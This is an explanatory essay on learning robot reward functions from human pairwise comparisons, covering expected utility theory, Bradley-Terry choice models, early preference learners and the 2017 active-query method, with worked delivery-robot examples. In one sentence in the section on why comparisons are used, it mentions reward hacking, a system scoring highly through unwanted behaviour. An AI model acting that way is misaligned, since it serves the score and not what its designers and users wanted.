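# Learning robot reward functions from human comparisons, and the assumption that people maximise expected utility

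## Rewards, comparisons and expected utility: the ideas needed

Preference-based reward learning methods find out what a person wants from a robot by asking them to choose between examples of its behaviour. The person watches pairs of runs and picks the better run in each pair. A program fits a scoring rule, called the reward function, to these choices, and the robot plans its behaviour to get the highest expected score. In *CRED* (2026), for example, participants made six such comparisons per task, and the researchers then ran the inferred reward functions on physical robots.

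To learn a reward function from people's comparisons, the program needs a model of how people choose. The usual model assumes that people try to maximise expected utility, an idea from economics and philosophy, but sometimes make random mistakes.

### A robot with two routes

A delivery robot has to take a parcel across a town centre. It can take the long way along an empty street and be certain to arrive on time, or it can cut through a crowded square. On 98% of trips through the square, it arrives three minutes early and touches nobody; on the other 2%, it brushes against a pedestrian. The customer values an on-time delivery at 7, an early one at 10, and one with a collision at −100.

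A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment: where the robot is, how fast it is moving, where the pedestrians are. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as turning or braking. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions in one run. Since a trajectory can contain thousands of numbers, designers summarise it with a handful of *features*, written φ. Three will do here: whether the parcel arrived (1 or 0), how many minutes early it was, and whether the robot touched anyone (1 or 0). The *reward* of a trajectory ξ is then a weighted sum of its features:

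$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \varphi(\xi) = w_1\varphi_1(\xi) + w_2\varphi_2(\xi) + w_3\varphi_3(\xi)$$

With weights of 7, 1 and −110, the slow run scores 7, the clean fast run scores 7 + 3 = 10, and the run with the collision scores 7 + 3 − 110 = −100. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) describes a software library for this kind of learning that uses the same linear form. The designer supplies the features and the library estimates only the weights, a common simplification that keeps the calculations manageable.

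A *Markov decision process* consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The robot's planner searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, often with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

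The single policy "cut through the square" can produce either the clean run or the collision, depending on what the pedestrians do. So the planner has to compare probability distributions over trajectories, and under the standard definition of its task, it compares them by their average, or expected, reward.

### Why ask for comparisons

Setting the weights by hand is hard. Few people could say whether brushing against a stranger is as bad as 110 minutes of delay or 160. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that experts may spend a long time adjusting such trade-offs to avoid reward hacking, where a system earns a high score through behaviour that nobody wanted.

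Another option is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person demonstrates the task and an algorithm infers the reward that would make the demonstration sensible. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, argue that people find many robot motions difficult to demonstrate, such as those of an arm with many joints or an aggressive driving manoeuvre. They add that people also struggle to put a numerical reward on an action or a trajectory. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, also say good demonstrations are hard to get in robotics. A comparison avoids both problems. According to *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), someone who knows the task can usually tell which of two runs went better, even if they can't control the robot.

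Whether comparisons are also easier than ratings is less clear. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh hold that ratings put a higher cognitive load on users, but *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes the greater ease of comparisons as an assumption researchers make. White and colleagues, who were proposing their own rating method, found that participants thought ratings less demanding and less frustrating than comparisons. Ratings also let a person report that both runs were bad, which a forced choice between them does not allow.

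Learning from comparisons can also take many questions. An answer to "A or B?" carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, so a program needs many answers or very well-chosen questions. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, covering every pair of options would have taken 153 comparisons. Participants completed about 41 before the 30-minute limit, and the researchers reported severe fatigue. Many robotics methods use earlier answers to choose the next question, but this study did not, so its total is close to a worst case. Still, it suggests that a whole session can be hard even if each comparison is easy.

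### Lotteries and expected utility

In decision theory, a *lottery* is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The fast route is a lottery with a 98% chance of the early delivery and a 2% chance of the collision. The slow route is a lottery too, though a dull one, with a single outcome at 100%. To find the *expected utility* of a lottery L, multiply the utility u of each outcome by its probability p and add up:

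$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k\,u(o_k)$$

This gives 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−100) = 9.8 − 2 = 7.8 for the fast route and 7 for the slow one. On these numbers, the robot should cut through the square.

One argument for averaging in this way, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, appeals to the long run. If someone takes the same gamble many times, independently, the average utility per gamble will almost certainly end up close to the expected utility. The entry objects that people choose a career or a spouse only a few times. The argument applies better to a delivery company that sends robots across the square every day.

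The more influential argument starts from preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), asked what someone's preferences between lotteries would have to be like for expected utility to describe them. The modern version of their theorem has four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
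- **Transitivity.** If the person likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then they like C at least as much as A.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If the person likes B at least as much as A, this does not change when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with some third lottery C.

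If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, they rank lotteries as if by the expected value of some utility function u. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. The theorem does not require the person to calculate anything.

Continuity rules out treating an outcome as infinitely bad. A customer who would refuse to accept any chance of a collision, however tiny, to save three minutes violates it, and no finite weight on the contact feature can represent that customer's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that many people who say they would never risk death for $10 would still cross a street to pick up a dropped $10 bill.

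Independence is the axiom most responsible for the averaging in expected utility. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the shop is closed, in which case the robot stays at the depot under either plan. Someone who satisfies independence ignores this possibility when choosing a route, because it is the same under both plans. If they prefer the square when the shop is certainly open, they still prefer it when the shop might be closed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern never listed this condition. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, trace how the original proof relied on it without stating it. The proof mixes whole classes of equally good lotteries, which makes sense only if swapping one lottery for an equally good one never changes how good the mixture is. Jacob Marschak and John Nash first published the condition, in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*.

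These axioms are easiest to defend as advice about how to choose, but reward learning requires a description of how people actually choose. The theorem's appeal as a standard of rationality doesn't justify fitting a reward to human answers, since a person may agree that the axioms are sensible and still break them. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models from human feedback, Lambert calls the theorem the result that justifies fitting a single numerical reward. He then argues that essentially none of its conditions hold in his field, because preferences drift during labelling and depend on how the question is framed.

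### Ordinal and cardinal utility

*Ordinal* utility only ranks outcomes. The customer ranks the early delivery first, the punctual one second and the collision last, and the numbers 10, 7 and −100 express this ranking no better than 10, 7 and −200 do. But with −200 the fast route has an expected utility of 9.8 − 4 = 5.8, and now the slow route wins. The ranking of outcomes is the same in both cases and the advice is different, so a ranking can't be enough to choose between lotteries. (The switch comes at −140, which corresponds to a contact weight of −150. It does matter whether a collision is as bad as 110 minutes or 160.)

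Choices between lotteries need *cardinal* utility, which also fixes the relative size of the gaps between outcomes. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, proposed measuring these gaps with lotteries. An experimenter offers the customer a choice between the punctual delivery for certain and a gamble between the early delivery and the collision, then adjusts the odds until the customer is indifferent. A customer with utilities of 10 for the early delivery, 7 for the punctual one and −100 for the collision will accept up to a 2.7% chance of collision (3/110). If the collision has a utility of −200 instead, the limit is 1.4% (3/210). The 2% risk in the square falls between these two limits.

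The zero point and unit of utility remain arbitrary, as they are for temperature, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change any choice.

### Expected utility is not the same as risk neutrality

Someone is *risk-neutral* about a quantity if they value a gamble at the average amount of it that they would get. A person can maximise expected utility without being risk-neutral about money. Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example is a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chances. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average, and Bernoulli thought that a rich man would be sensible to buy it for 9,000 but a pauper would not. Both can be maximising expected utility, because each extra ducat adds less utility for someone who already has many. The curve of utility against money therefore flattens out, and it bends sharply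 over this range for the pauper.

The same can happen with a robot's reward. Suppose a second customer agrees with every number in the reward function, so the three runs score 7, 10 and −100 in total. This customer's utility is a curved function of that total, with u(7) = 7, u(10) = 10 and u(−100) = −200. The customer maximises expected utility and so prefers the slow route, which has an expected utility of 7, to the route through the square, which has 5.8. A planner that knows the reward function perfectly and maximises the average total reward will send the robot through the square.

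Changing the contact weight from −110 to −210, so that the run with the collision scores −200, would correct the ranking of the two routes but make other comparisons wrong. When nothing is uncertain, the second customer finds the run with the collision as bad as a clean delivery 107 minutes late, since both total −100. With the new weight, the robot would accept a delay of 207 minutes to avoid the same collision. Strongly disliking collisions is different from disliking risk, even where both lead to the same choice.

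This assumes both that people weight utilities by their probabilities and that utility is the sum of reward. A model in which utility is a curved function of that sum makes only the first assumption.

Some kinds of caution are inconsistent with maximising expected utility. In a problem due to the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Set the utility of nothing to zero. If these people maximise expected utility, the first preference means that 0.34 u(2400) is greater than 0.33 u(2500), and the second means that it is smaller, so no utility function can fit both. In the first choice, both options include a 66% chance of $2,400. The second choice replaces this with a 66% chance of nothing and is otherwise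 the same. Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, a change shared by both options should not affect which one people prefer. Descriptive theories such as prospect theory, which allows for people distorting probabilities, are meant to account for choices like these.

### The logistic choice model

Real people also give inconsistent answers, especially when two options are close. Reward-learning methods usually handle this with a formula that statisticians and psychologists developed for paired comparisons. If V(A) and V(B) are the values of two options to a person, the probability that they choose A is

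$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(V(A) - V(B))}}$$

This is the *logistic choice model*, also called the Bradley–Terry, Boltzmann or "noisily rational" model. The parameter β controls how noisy the person's choices are. When β = 0, they choose either option with equal probability, and when β is large, they almost always choose the more valuable one.

When the first customer chooses between the two routes as lotteries, the fast route's value is higher by 7.8 − 7 = 0.8. The model gives a 69% chance of choosing the fast route with β = 1, and a 98% chance with β = 5. If the customer instead watches recordings of a slow run and a clean fast run, both outcomes are known, so the values are the total rewards, 7 and 10. With β = 1, the chance of choosing the fast run is then 95%.

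Only differences in value appear in the formula, so adding a constant to every value changes nothing. Since β multiplies the difference, doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β. From the answers alone, researchers can't tell whether a person cares a lot or makes few mistakes, so they either fix the scale of the weights or β, or measure β separately. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) includes a user study that measures β. The researchers showed each participant five known reward functions and asked for five comparisons under each, along with five demonstrations. Because they knew the reward functions, they could estimate β from the participants' mistakes.

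The model allows for random mistakes, but a consistent attitude to risk is not random. Suppose the cautious second customer chooses the slow route ten times in a row. If the program assumes risk neutrality, the correct reward weights and β = 1, each of those answers has a probability of 31%, and all ten together have a probability of less than one in 100,000. If the program can adjust the weights, it will therefore infer a harsher penalty for collisions than the customer actually holds.

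## From paired comparisons in psychology to the first robot learners, 1927 to 2014

The logistic choice model is decades older than robot learning. Psychologists and statisticians developed it and a closely related model to measure things like taste and the quality of handwriting. Expected reward came from separate work on planning, and researchers only later combined the two.

### Noisy choices between sure things

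In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, described a way to measure qualities that have no natural unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. An observer who compares the same two specimens many times will sometimes change their mind. Thurstone supposed that the impression each specimen makes varies between comparisons, and that the observer picks whichever makes the better impression at the time. If two specimens are close in quality, the observer's answers will often conflict, so the proportion of answers favouring each specimen can be used to measure their difference in quality.

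He defined his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Let x₁₂ be the number of standard deviations that corresponds, on that curve, to the proportion of answers favouring specimen 1. Then

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

where S₁ and S₂ are the specimens' positions on the scale, σ₁ and σ₂ are the sizes of the fluctuations, and r is the correlation between them. (An observer in a generous mood may think better of both specimens, which makes r positive.) If every pair has its own r, there are always more unknowns than equations, so Thurstone worked through a series of simplified cases. In the simplest, Case V, all impressions fluctuate independently and by the same amount. A specimen that wins 76% of the time is then one unit better than its rival.

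The full law allows judgments of an ambiguous specimen to be noisier than judgments of a clear one. Case V assumes equal noise for every specimen, as does the logistic model when it uses one β for every question.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his interest to tests of taste and smell, where people judge more easily if they have only a few samples in front of them. The model gives each item i a positive "worth" πᵢ and sets

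$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

which is the logistic formula again, with π = e^{βV}. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used it in the late 1920s to rate chess players. In practice it gives nearly the same results as Thurstone's Case V.

One of Bradley's examples is a taste test of four versions of a product. Tasters made 372 comparisons, but none between the third and fourth versions. The fitted worths of those two versions are 0.229 and 0.143, so the model predicts that tasters would choose the third over the fourth 62% of the time. Reward learning relies on the same kind of prediction, since a robot has to rank far more trajectories than anyone could compare.

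In another example, two judges compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. Each diet appeared in ten of each judge's comparisons. The first judge chose the first diet once, and the second judge chose it seven times. When the two judges' results were pooled, the diets won 8, 12 and 10 comparisons, and a statistical test found no significant difference between them. The judges had opposite tastes, but a model that gives each diet a single worth for both judges treats their disagreement as noise.

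In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from an assumption about choice, now known as Luce's choice axiom. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives the derivation. Suppose a customer picks an empty street 50% of the time, a park 30% and a square 20%. If the square closes, then under the axiom the ratio of street to park choices stays at 50 to 30, so the customer picks the street 62.5% of the time. Choices satisfy the axiom exactly when each option can be assigned a fixed positive number and people choose it in proportion to that number. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

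None of these models was a theory of risk. The observers compared handwriting or pork that they had in front of them, and the probabilities in the models describe how consistently a person chooses, not how likely an accident is. A researcher could ask people to compare two gambles and fit a worth to each one, but relating a gamble's worth to the worths of its possible outcomes takes a further assumption. Frederick Mosteller, who worked out Thurstone's Case V in detail in 1951, published an experiment on bets with Philip Nogee in the same year. To get a utility of money from people's answers, they also had to assume that people maximise expected utility.

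### Expected reward in learning from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning had expectation built in from the start, because a planner in a Markov decision process maximises expected total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning took this over. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begin with the observation that they can both drive, but couldn't confidently write down a reward function for driving well. They assume that the reward in each state s is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), and that a demonstrator is trying to maximise it. With a discount factor γ, the value of a policy π is

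$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w\cdot\varphi(s_t)\right] = w \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \varphi(s_t)\right] = w\cdot\mu(\pi)$$

The vector μ(π) contains the policy's *feature expectations*, the average amount of each feature that the policy accumulates. If we ignore the discount, the delivery robot's route through the square has feature expectations of 1 parcel delivered, 3 minutes early and 0.02 collisions. With weights of 7, 1 and −110, the route's value is 7 + 3 − 2.2 = 7.8, as before.

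This reduces imitation to matching averages. If a robot's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, then its value is within ε of theirs for any weights of total size at most 1. The robot can therefore perform nearly as well as the demonstrator without ever finding out the true weights. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Pick any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
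2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is smaller than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

At the end, a person can pick a policy from the list. Alternatively, the program can choose one at random before each run, with probabilities set so that the averages are close to the demonstrator's.

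The mixing shows the role of expectation. Suppose speed is the only feature and the demonstrator always drives at 50 km/h. A robot that tosses a coin before each trip to choose between 30 and 70 matches the demonstrator perfectly, because its expected speed is also 50. If a feature counts the people a robot bumps into, bumping into one person on every fiftieth trip is equivalent to bumping into ten people on every five-hundredth. A demonstrator who is risk-neutral about total reward would agree, but others might not, and the guarantee doesn't cover them. A designer could add squared speed as a feature to distinguish the steady driver from the coin-tosser, but would have to think of it in advance.

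Abbeel and Ng's first experiments could not have exposed this problem. Outcomes in their simulated grid were uncertain, because 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. But the "expert" was a program that maximised expected reward, so the assumption was true by construction.

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) replaced the single best guess at the reward with a probability distribution over possible rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* lists it, along with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, as one of the approaches that built on the basic framework. Their method starts from a prior over reward functions and updates it using a model of how the demonstrator acts:

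$$P(a \mid s, R) \propto e^{\alpha\,Q^*(s,a;R)}$$

Here Q\* is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and α measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. With two actions, this is the logistic choice model, where the values are now expected rewards. The formula assumes that the demonstrator is risk neutral apart from random mistakes.

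The distribution over rewards usually has no simple form, so Ramachandran and Amir drew samples from it. They also showed that a robot can minimise its expected loss by planning with the mean of the distribution. This result depends on the value of a policy being linear in the reward.

### The first learners that used comparisons of behaviour

Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag were interested in robot swarms. A designer may know what a swarm should do as a group but not what reward to give each robot. The designer can't easily demonstrate the behaviour either, but can still compare runs. The researchers' first system appeared in 2011, and *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) added a way to choose which behaviour to show next.

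In both systems the robot demonstrates a policy, the expert says whether the run is better than the best one so far, and the program updates its scoring rule and looks for a new policy to show. The designer doesn't have to supply features, because the program groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes a run by a vector u, the fraction of time it spends in each cluster. The program scores a run as w · u, where w is a vector of weights. It looks for small weights that put each preferred run ahead of its rival by at least 1, with a penalty for every shortfall. This method is a ranking version of the support vector machine, a standard classification method, and unlike the Bradley–Terry model it doesn't model how often people make mistakes.

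The program then has to score policies, which can produce different runs on different occasions. Akrour and colleagues define the value of a policy as the average score of its runs:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\pi}[\,w\cdot u\,]$$

They say the value is "naturally defined" this way and give no further argument. The expert has compared only finished runs, whose outcomes are already known, so the answers give no evidence about whether averaging is right.

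To choose the next policy, APRIL uses all the weights that fit the expert's answers so far. A new run divides them into weights that rank it above the current best run and weights that rank it below. APRIL looks for a policy whose runs would give the highest value on average, assuming the expert keeps whichever of the two runs they prefer. Calculating this exactly is intractable, so the program approximates it by training one support vector machine for each possible answer.

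Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two simulated problems. In one, an underpowered car has to get to the top of a hill. In the other, a program sets a cancer patient's drug dose each month for a year, trading tumour size against toxicity. APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning after 15 comparisons on both problems. Inverse reinforcement learning, which was given an expert demonstration, needed only two iterations on the cancer problem and about seven on the hill. The small number of comparisons is encouraging, but the results provide little evidence of how well APRIL would learn from people, because a fixed rule stood in for the human expert. In the cancer problem, the rule preferred whichever patient ended the year with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity.

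Also in 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli published a Bayesian method that gave an expert pairs of short runs to compare, with both runs in a pair starting from the same state. The method kept a probability distribution over the policies the expert might have in mind and used that distribution to choose the next pair.

In 2013, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, had people train a real robot. The robot, a Baxter, moved groceries across a checkout, and its users cared about things like keeping egg cartons upright and knives away from people. It proposed a trajectory, and the user either clicked on a better one in a ranked list or moved the arm by hand to fix part of the path. The user's trajectory didn't have to be the best possible, only better than the robot's. The program then updated its weights:

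$$w \leftarrow w + \varphi(\text{user's trajectory}) - \varphi(\text{robot's trajectory})$$

In the delivery robot example, all the weights start at zero. The robot proposes a fast run with a collision, with features (1, 3, 1), and the customer prefers the slow run, with features (1, 0, 0). The weights become (0, −3, −1), so the program penalises being early as well as colliding, because the comparison doesn't show which one the customer objected to. It therefore proposes the slow run next. The customer prefers a clean fast run, (1, 3, 0), and the weights become (0, 0, −1). This removes the mistaken penalty for being early, but the program hasn't yet learned that being early is good.

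If each correction closes, on average, at least a fixed fraction of the gap to the best trajectory, the robot's average shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T rounds. Jain and colleagues compared their method with one that treated every correction as an optimal demonstration. Theirs scored 0.83 on a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect, and the other scored 0.46. In their user study, five people trained the robot on ten tasks. Each task took about three clicks, two corrections by hand and five and a half minutes on average.

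Jain and colleagues assume that the user has a scoring function, but not that the user can report its values. Their robot picks a whole trajectory and treats the outcome as certain, so it doesn't have to average over possible outcomes. A user who wants the knife further away is presumably still thinking about the risk of an accident. But the weight on distance already reflects the user's attitude to that risk, so the program doesn't have to represent it separately.

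Some researchers still asked people for numerical ratings rather than comparisons. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) had a person rate a robot's attempts at grasping, and their program chose which attempts the person would rate.

### Methods that used only rankings

Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues wanted to avoid numerical utility altogether. Patients in the cancer simulation can die, so anyone writing a reward function for it has to decide how many units of tumour growth are as bad as a death. The researchers worked from preferences between outcomes instead, in a 2011 paper and a longer one by Fürnkranz and colleagues the next year. Their method could also leave two outcomes unranked, which expected utility theory's completeness axiom forbids.

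As Akrour and colleagues describe the 2011 version, the program tries each available action in a given state and then follows its current policy to the end of the run. It ranks the actions by how these runs turn out. It learns from many such rankings which action to prefer in each state, then repeats the process with the resulting policy.

Róbert Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2014) ranked whole policies. They ran two policies repeatedly and estimated how often a run of one was preferable to a run of the other. An evolutionary search kept the winners and varied them to produce new candidates.

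Counting wins doesn't require utilities, but it ignores the size of each win. The delivery robot's fast route beats its slow route in 98% of paired runs, no matter how bad a collision is. A customer who would give up three minutes to avoid a 2% chance of a collision cannot express this preference by ranking finished runs.

Majority wins can also go round in circles. Rank five outcomes from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and take three policies:

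- A always produces outcome 3.
- B produces outcome 4 with probability 60% and outcome 1 otherwise.
- C produces outcome 5 with probability 40% and outcome 2 otherwise.

B beats A 60% of the time, C beats B 64% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. The person's ranking of outcomes is consistent, but no policy is best, because each one loses to another more often than it wins. A program needs an additional rule to pick one. One such rule is to count how many other policies each policy beats, but here that gives a three-way tie. Expected utility can't produce such a cycle, because it gives each policy a single number.

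A ranking of whole policies is also hard to apply in a new place, where the delivery robot would need new comparisons. With a learned reward, it can plan a route through a town the customer has never seen it cross, as long as the same features matter there.

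## The standard robotics method of 2017, step by step

By 2014, researchers had programs that used earlier answers to pick the next question, and others that kept a probability distribution over what the expert might want. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues combined both ideas in a program that also computes a new pair of runs, down to the individual steering commands, rather than picking two from a list. It designs the pair so that the answer will count against as many candidate reward functions as possible. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* calls this the dominant way of choosing questions in the years that followed.

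The method keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the reward weights w, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a large sample of weight vectors from the belief.
2. Use the sample to compute two trajectories whose comparison would be informative.
3. Show both to the person and ask which is better. This question is a *preference query*.
4. Update the belief with the answer and go back to step 1.

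After the last answer, the robot averages the weights over its belief and plans with the result. Much of this method is still in use. *CRED* defines its reward functions with linear features and weight vectors of length one, and the program in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) draws a new sample after every answer.

### A world without chance

The method needs a model of how the robot and its surroundings move. Write x for the state, u for the robot's controls (steering and acceleration, for a car) and v for the actions of any other agents, such as a second car. The next state is then

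$$x^{t+1} = f(x^t, u^t, v^t)$$

Here f gives a single next state, not a distribution over several, so the dynamics are *deterministic*. The same starting state and actions always produce the same trajectory. In this model the delivery robot's trip through the square has one certain outcome and is not a lottery. The program has already computed whether the robot brushes against someone before it shows the run to anyone.

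The reward of a trajectory is w · φ(ξ), as before. Palan and colleagues, who built on the method in 2019, calculate the features at each moment and add them up over the run. For driving, the usual four features describe how well the car stays in its lane, keeps its speed, points along the road and avoids the other car. Katz, Maleki and colleagues, in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, give formulas for the same driving simulator. Their collision feature is

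$$-\exp\left(-(7\,\Delta x^2 + 3\,\Delta y^2)\right)$$

where Δx and Δy are the sideways and lengthwise distances between the two cars. It equals −1 when the cars are in the same place and approaches 0 as they separate. Lanes in the simulator are 0.17 units apart, so a car driving level with another in the next lane scores −0.82. The feature measures closeness and doesn't count crashes. A driver who keeps a wide gap in case something goes wrong will look the same as one who just likes space.

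The weight vector w must lie in the *unit ball*, meaning its length is at most 1. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), who restate and extend the 2017 method in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, explain that this limits the scale of the weights, which doesn't affect which trajectory a person prefers. The method has no separate β, so a short w describes someone whose answers are close to random, and the limit of 1 restricts how consistent a person's answers can be. If the features of two trajectories differ by a vector of length 2.8, no person in the model picks the better trajectory more than 94% of the time.

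### One answer, worked by hand

Let ψ = φ(A) − φ(B) be the difference between the features of the two trajectories, and let I be the answer, +1 for A and −1 for B. In this notation, the logistic choice model is

$$p(I \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-I\,w\cdot\psi)}$$

and Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$p(w \mid I) \propto p(I \mid w)\,p(w)$$

Suppose there are two features, speed and distance from other cars, and only three candidates for the weights: (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9). The first describes someone who cares mostly about speed, and the third someone who cares mostly about distance. Each candidate starts with a probability of one third. Trajectory A is fast and has features (2, 0). Trajectory B keeps its distance and has features (0, 2). The difference in features, A minus B, is ψ = (2, −2). The person picks B.

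| Candidate w | w · ψ | Probability of picking B | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1.6 | 0.168 | 0.333 | 0.112 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | −1.6 | 0.832 | 0.333 | 0.555 |

The last column is each probability of picking B divided by their sum, 1.5. The belief in the speed-lover is still 0.112 because, under the model, such a person would pick B by mistake about one time in six. The belief in the middle candidate doesn't change, because its 50% chance of picking B equals the average over all three.

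The program multiplies in one such factor for each further answer, which treats every answer as independent evidence. If it showed the same pair again and the person picked B again, the belief would move to 0.03, 0.26 and 0.71, even though a real person might only be remembering what they said the first time.

The rule also assumes that people are equally careful on every question. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, found some evidence against this in a small pilot study on driving. They estimated an average β of 1.6 for ordinary comparisons and 5.65 when the program also asked which feature had mattered most. The program that asked this extra question tended to pick pairs that differed in only a few features, which they suggest may have made the comparisons easier.

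### From three candidates to a whole ball

In practice the candidates are all the points in the unit ball, and the belief starts out uniform over them. Half of the ball gives a negative weight to any given feature, so the candidates include the weights of someone who wants the car to crash. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) note in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* that some of their randomly drawn simulated users reward the car for not following the road.

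After a few answers the belief no longer has a simple shape, so the program represents it by a sample. Bıyık and Sadigh draw 1,000 weight vectors with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm. A Metropolis algorithm starts at some point in the ball and proposes a random step. If the belief is higher at the new point, the algorithm takes the step. If the belief is only 30% as high there, it takes the step with a probability of 30% and otherwise stays put. Over many steps, the time it spends in each region becomes proportional to the belief in that region. The algorithm uses only the ratio of the belief at two points, so the program never has to calculate the constant that makes the belief add up to 1. The adaptive version also adjusts the size and direction of its proposals to fit the points it has visited.

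To make the sampling faster, the method replaces the logistic formula with an approximation:

$$p(I \mid w) \approx \min\left(1, \exp(I\,w\cdot\psi)\right)$$

Under the approximation, any candidate that ranks the chosen trajectory higher gets a likelihood of 1, whatever the margin. A candidate that ranks the rejected trajectory higher gets a lower likelihood, which falls as the margin grows. In the example, the three likelihoods for picking B are 0.20, 1 and 1, and the belief becomes 0.09, 0.45 and 0.45. The exact formula put the distance-lover well ahead of the middle candidate, but the approximation leaves them tied until the person answers a question on which the two candidates rank the trajectories differently.

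Taking logarithms shows what the approximation amounts to. Inside the ball,

$$\log p(w \mid I_1,\dots,I_n) = \text{constant} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\,-I_i\,w\cdot\psi_i)$$

so each answer subtracts a penalty equal to the size of the candidate's mistake. This is close to the ranking support vector machine that Akrour and colleagues used, which penalised any preferred run that failed to lead its rival by at least 1. Here the required lead is zero, and the result is a whole distribution instead of one best vector.

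The belief is also *log-concave*, meaning that its logarithm has no dips, so it can't have two separate peaks and the sampler can't get stuck on the wrong one. The exact logistic formula is log-concave too, so the approximation's only advantage is speed, and it loses some accuracy.

### Choosing the question that removes the most volume

Ideally, each question would cut away as many wrong candidates as possible. But because people make mistakes, no answer eliminates a candidate completely. Sadigh and colleagues therefore measure how much belief an answer takes away. Before the answer, the belief adds up to 1. Multiply it by the likelihood of the answer, leave out the final rescaling, and the total is smaller. The difference is the *volume removed*:

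$$\int p(w)\,\bigl(1 - p(I \mid w)\bigr)\,dw = \mathbb{E}_w\left[1 - p(I \mid w)\right]$$

The program doesn't know which answer it will get, so it looks for the question whose less useful answer removes the most:

$$\max_{x^0,\,v,\,u_A,\,u_B}\; \min\left\{\mathbb{E}_w\left[1 - p(I{=}{+}1 \mid w)\right],\; \mathbb{E}_w\left[1 - p(I{=}{-}1 \mid w)\right]\right\}$$

Under the exact logistic formula, the two volumes add up to 1, so the best possible score is 0.5, which a question gets when the program assigns both answers equal probability. The question in the worked example scores exactly 0.5. After the person picks B, the same question would score only 0.35, because the program now assigns B a higher probability. A better follow-up, which scores 0.49, tests whether the person would give up 2 units of speed for 1 unit of distance.

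The search runs over the starting state x⁰, the other agents' actions v, and the two control sequences u_A and u_B. As a Stanford AI Lab blog post about the method notes, both trajectories share the same starting state and the same behaviour by the other agents, so the person compares two ways of handling one situation. The second car therefore drives the same way in both trajectories, even if the robot cuts in front of it in only one.

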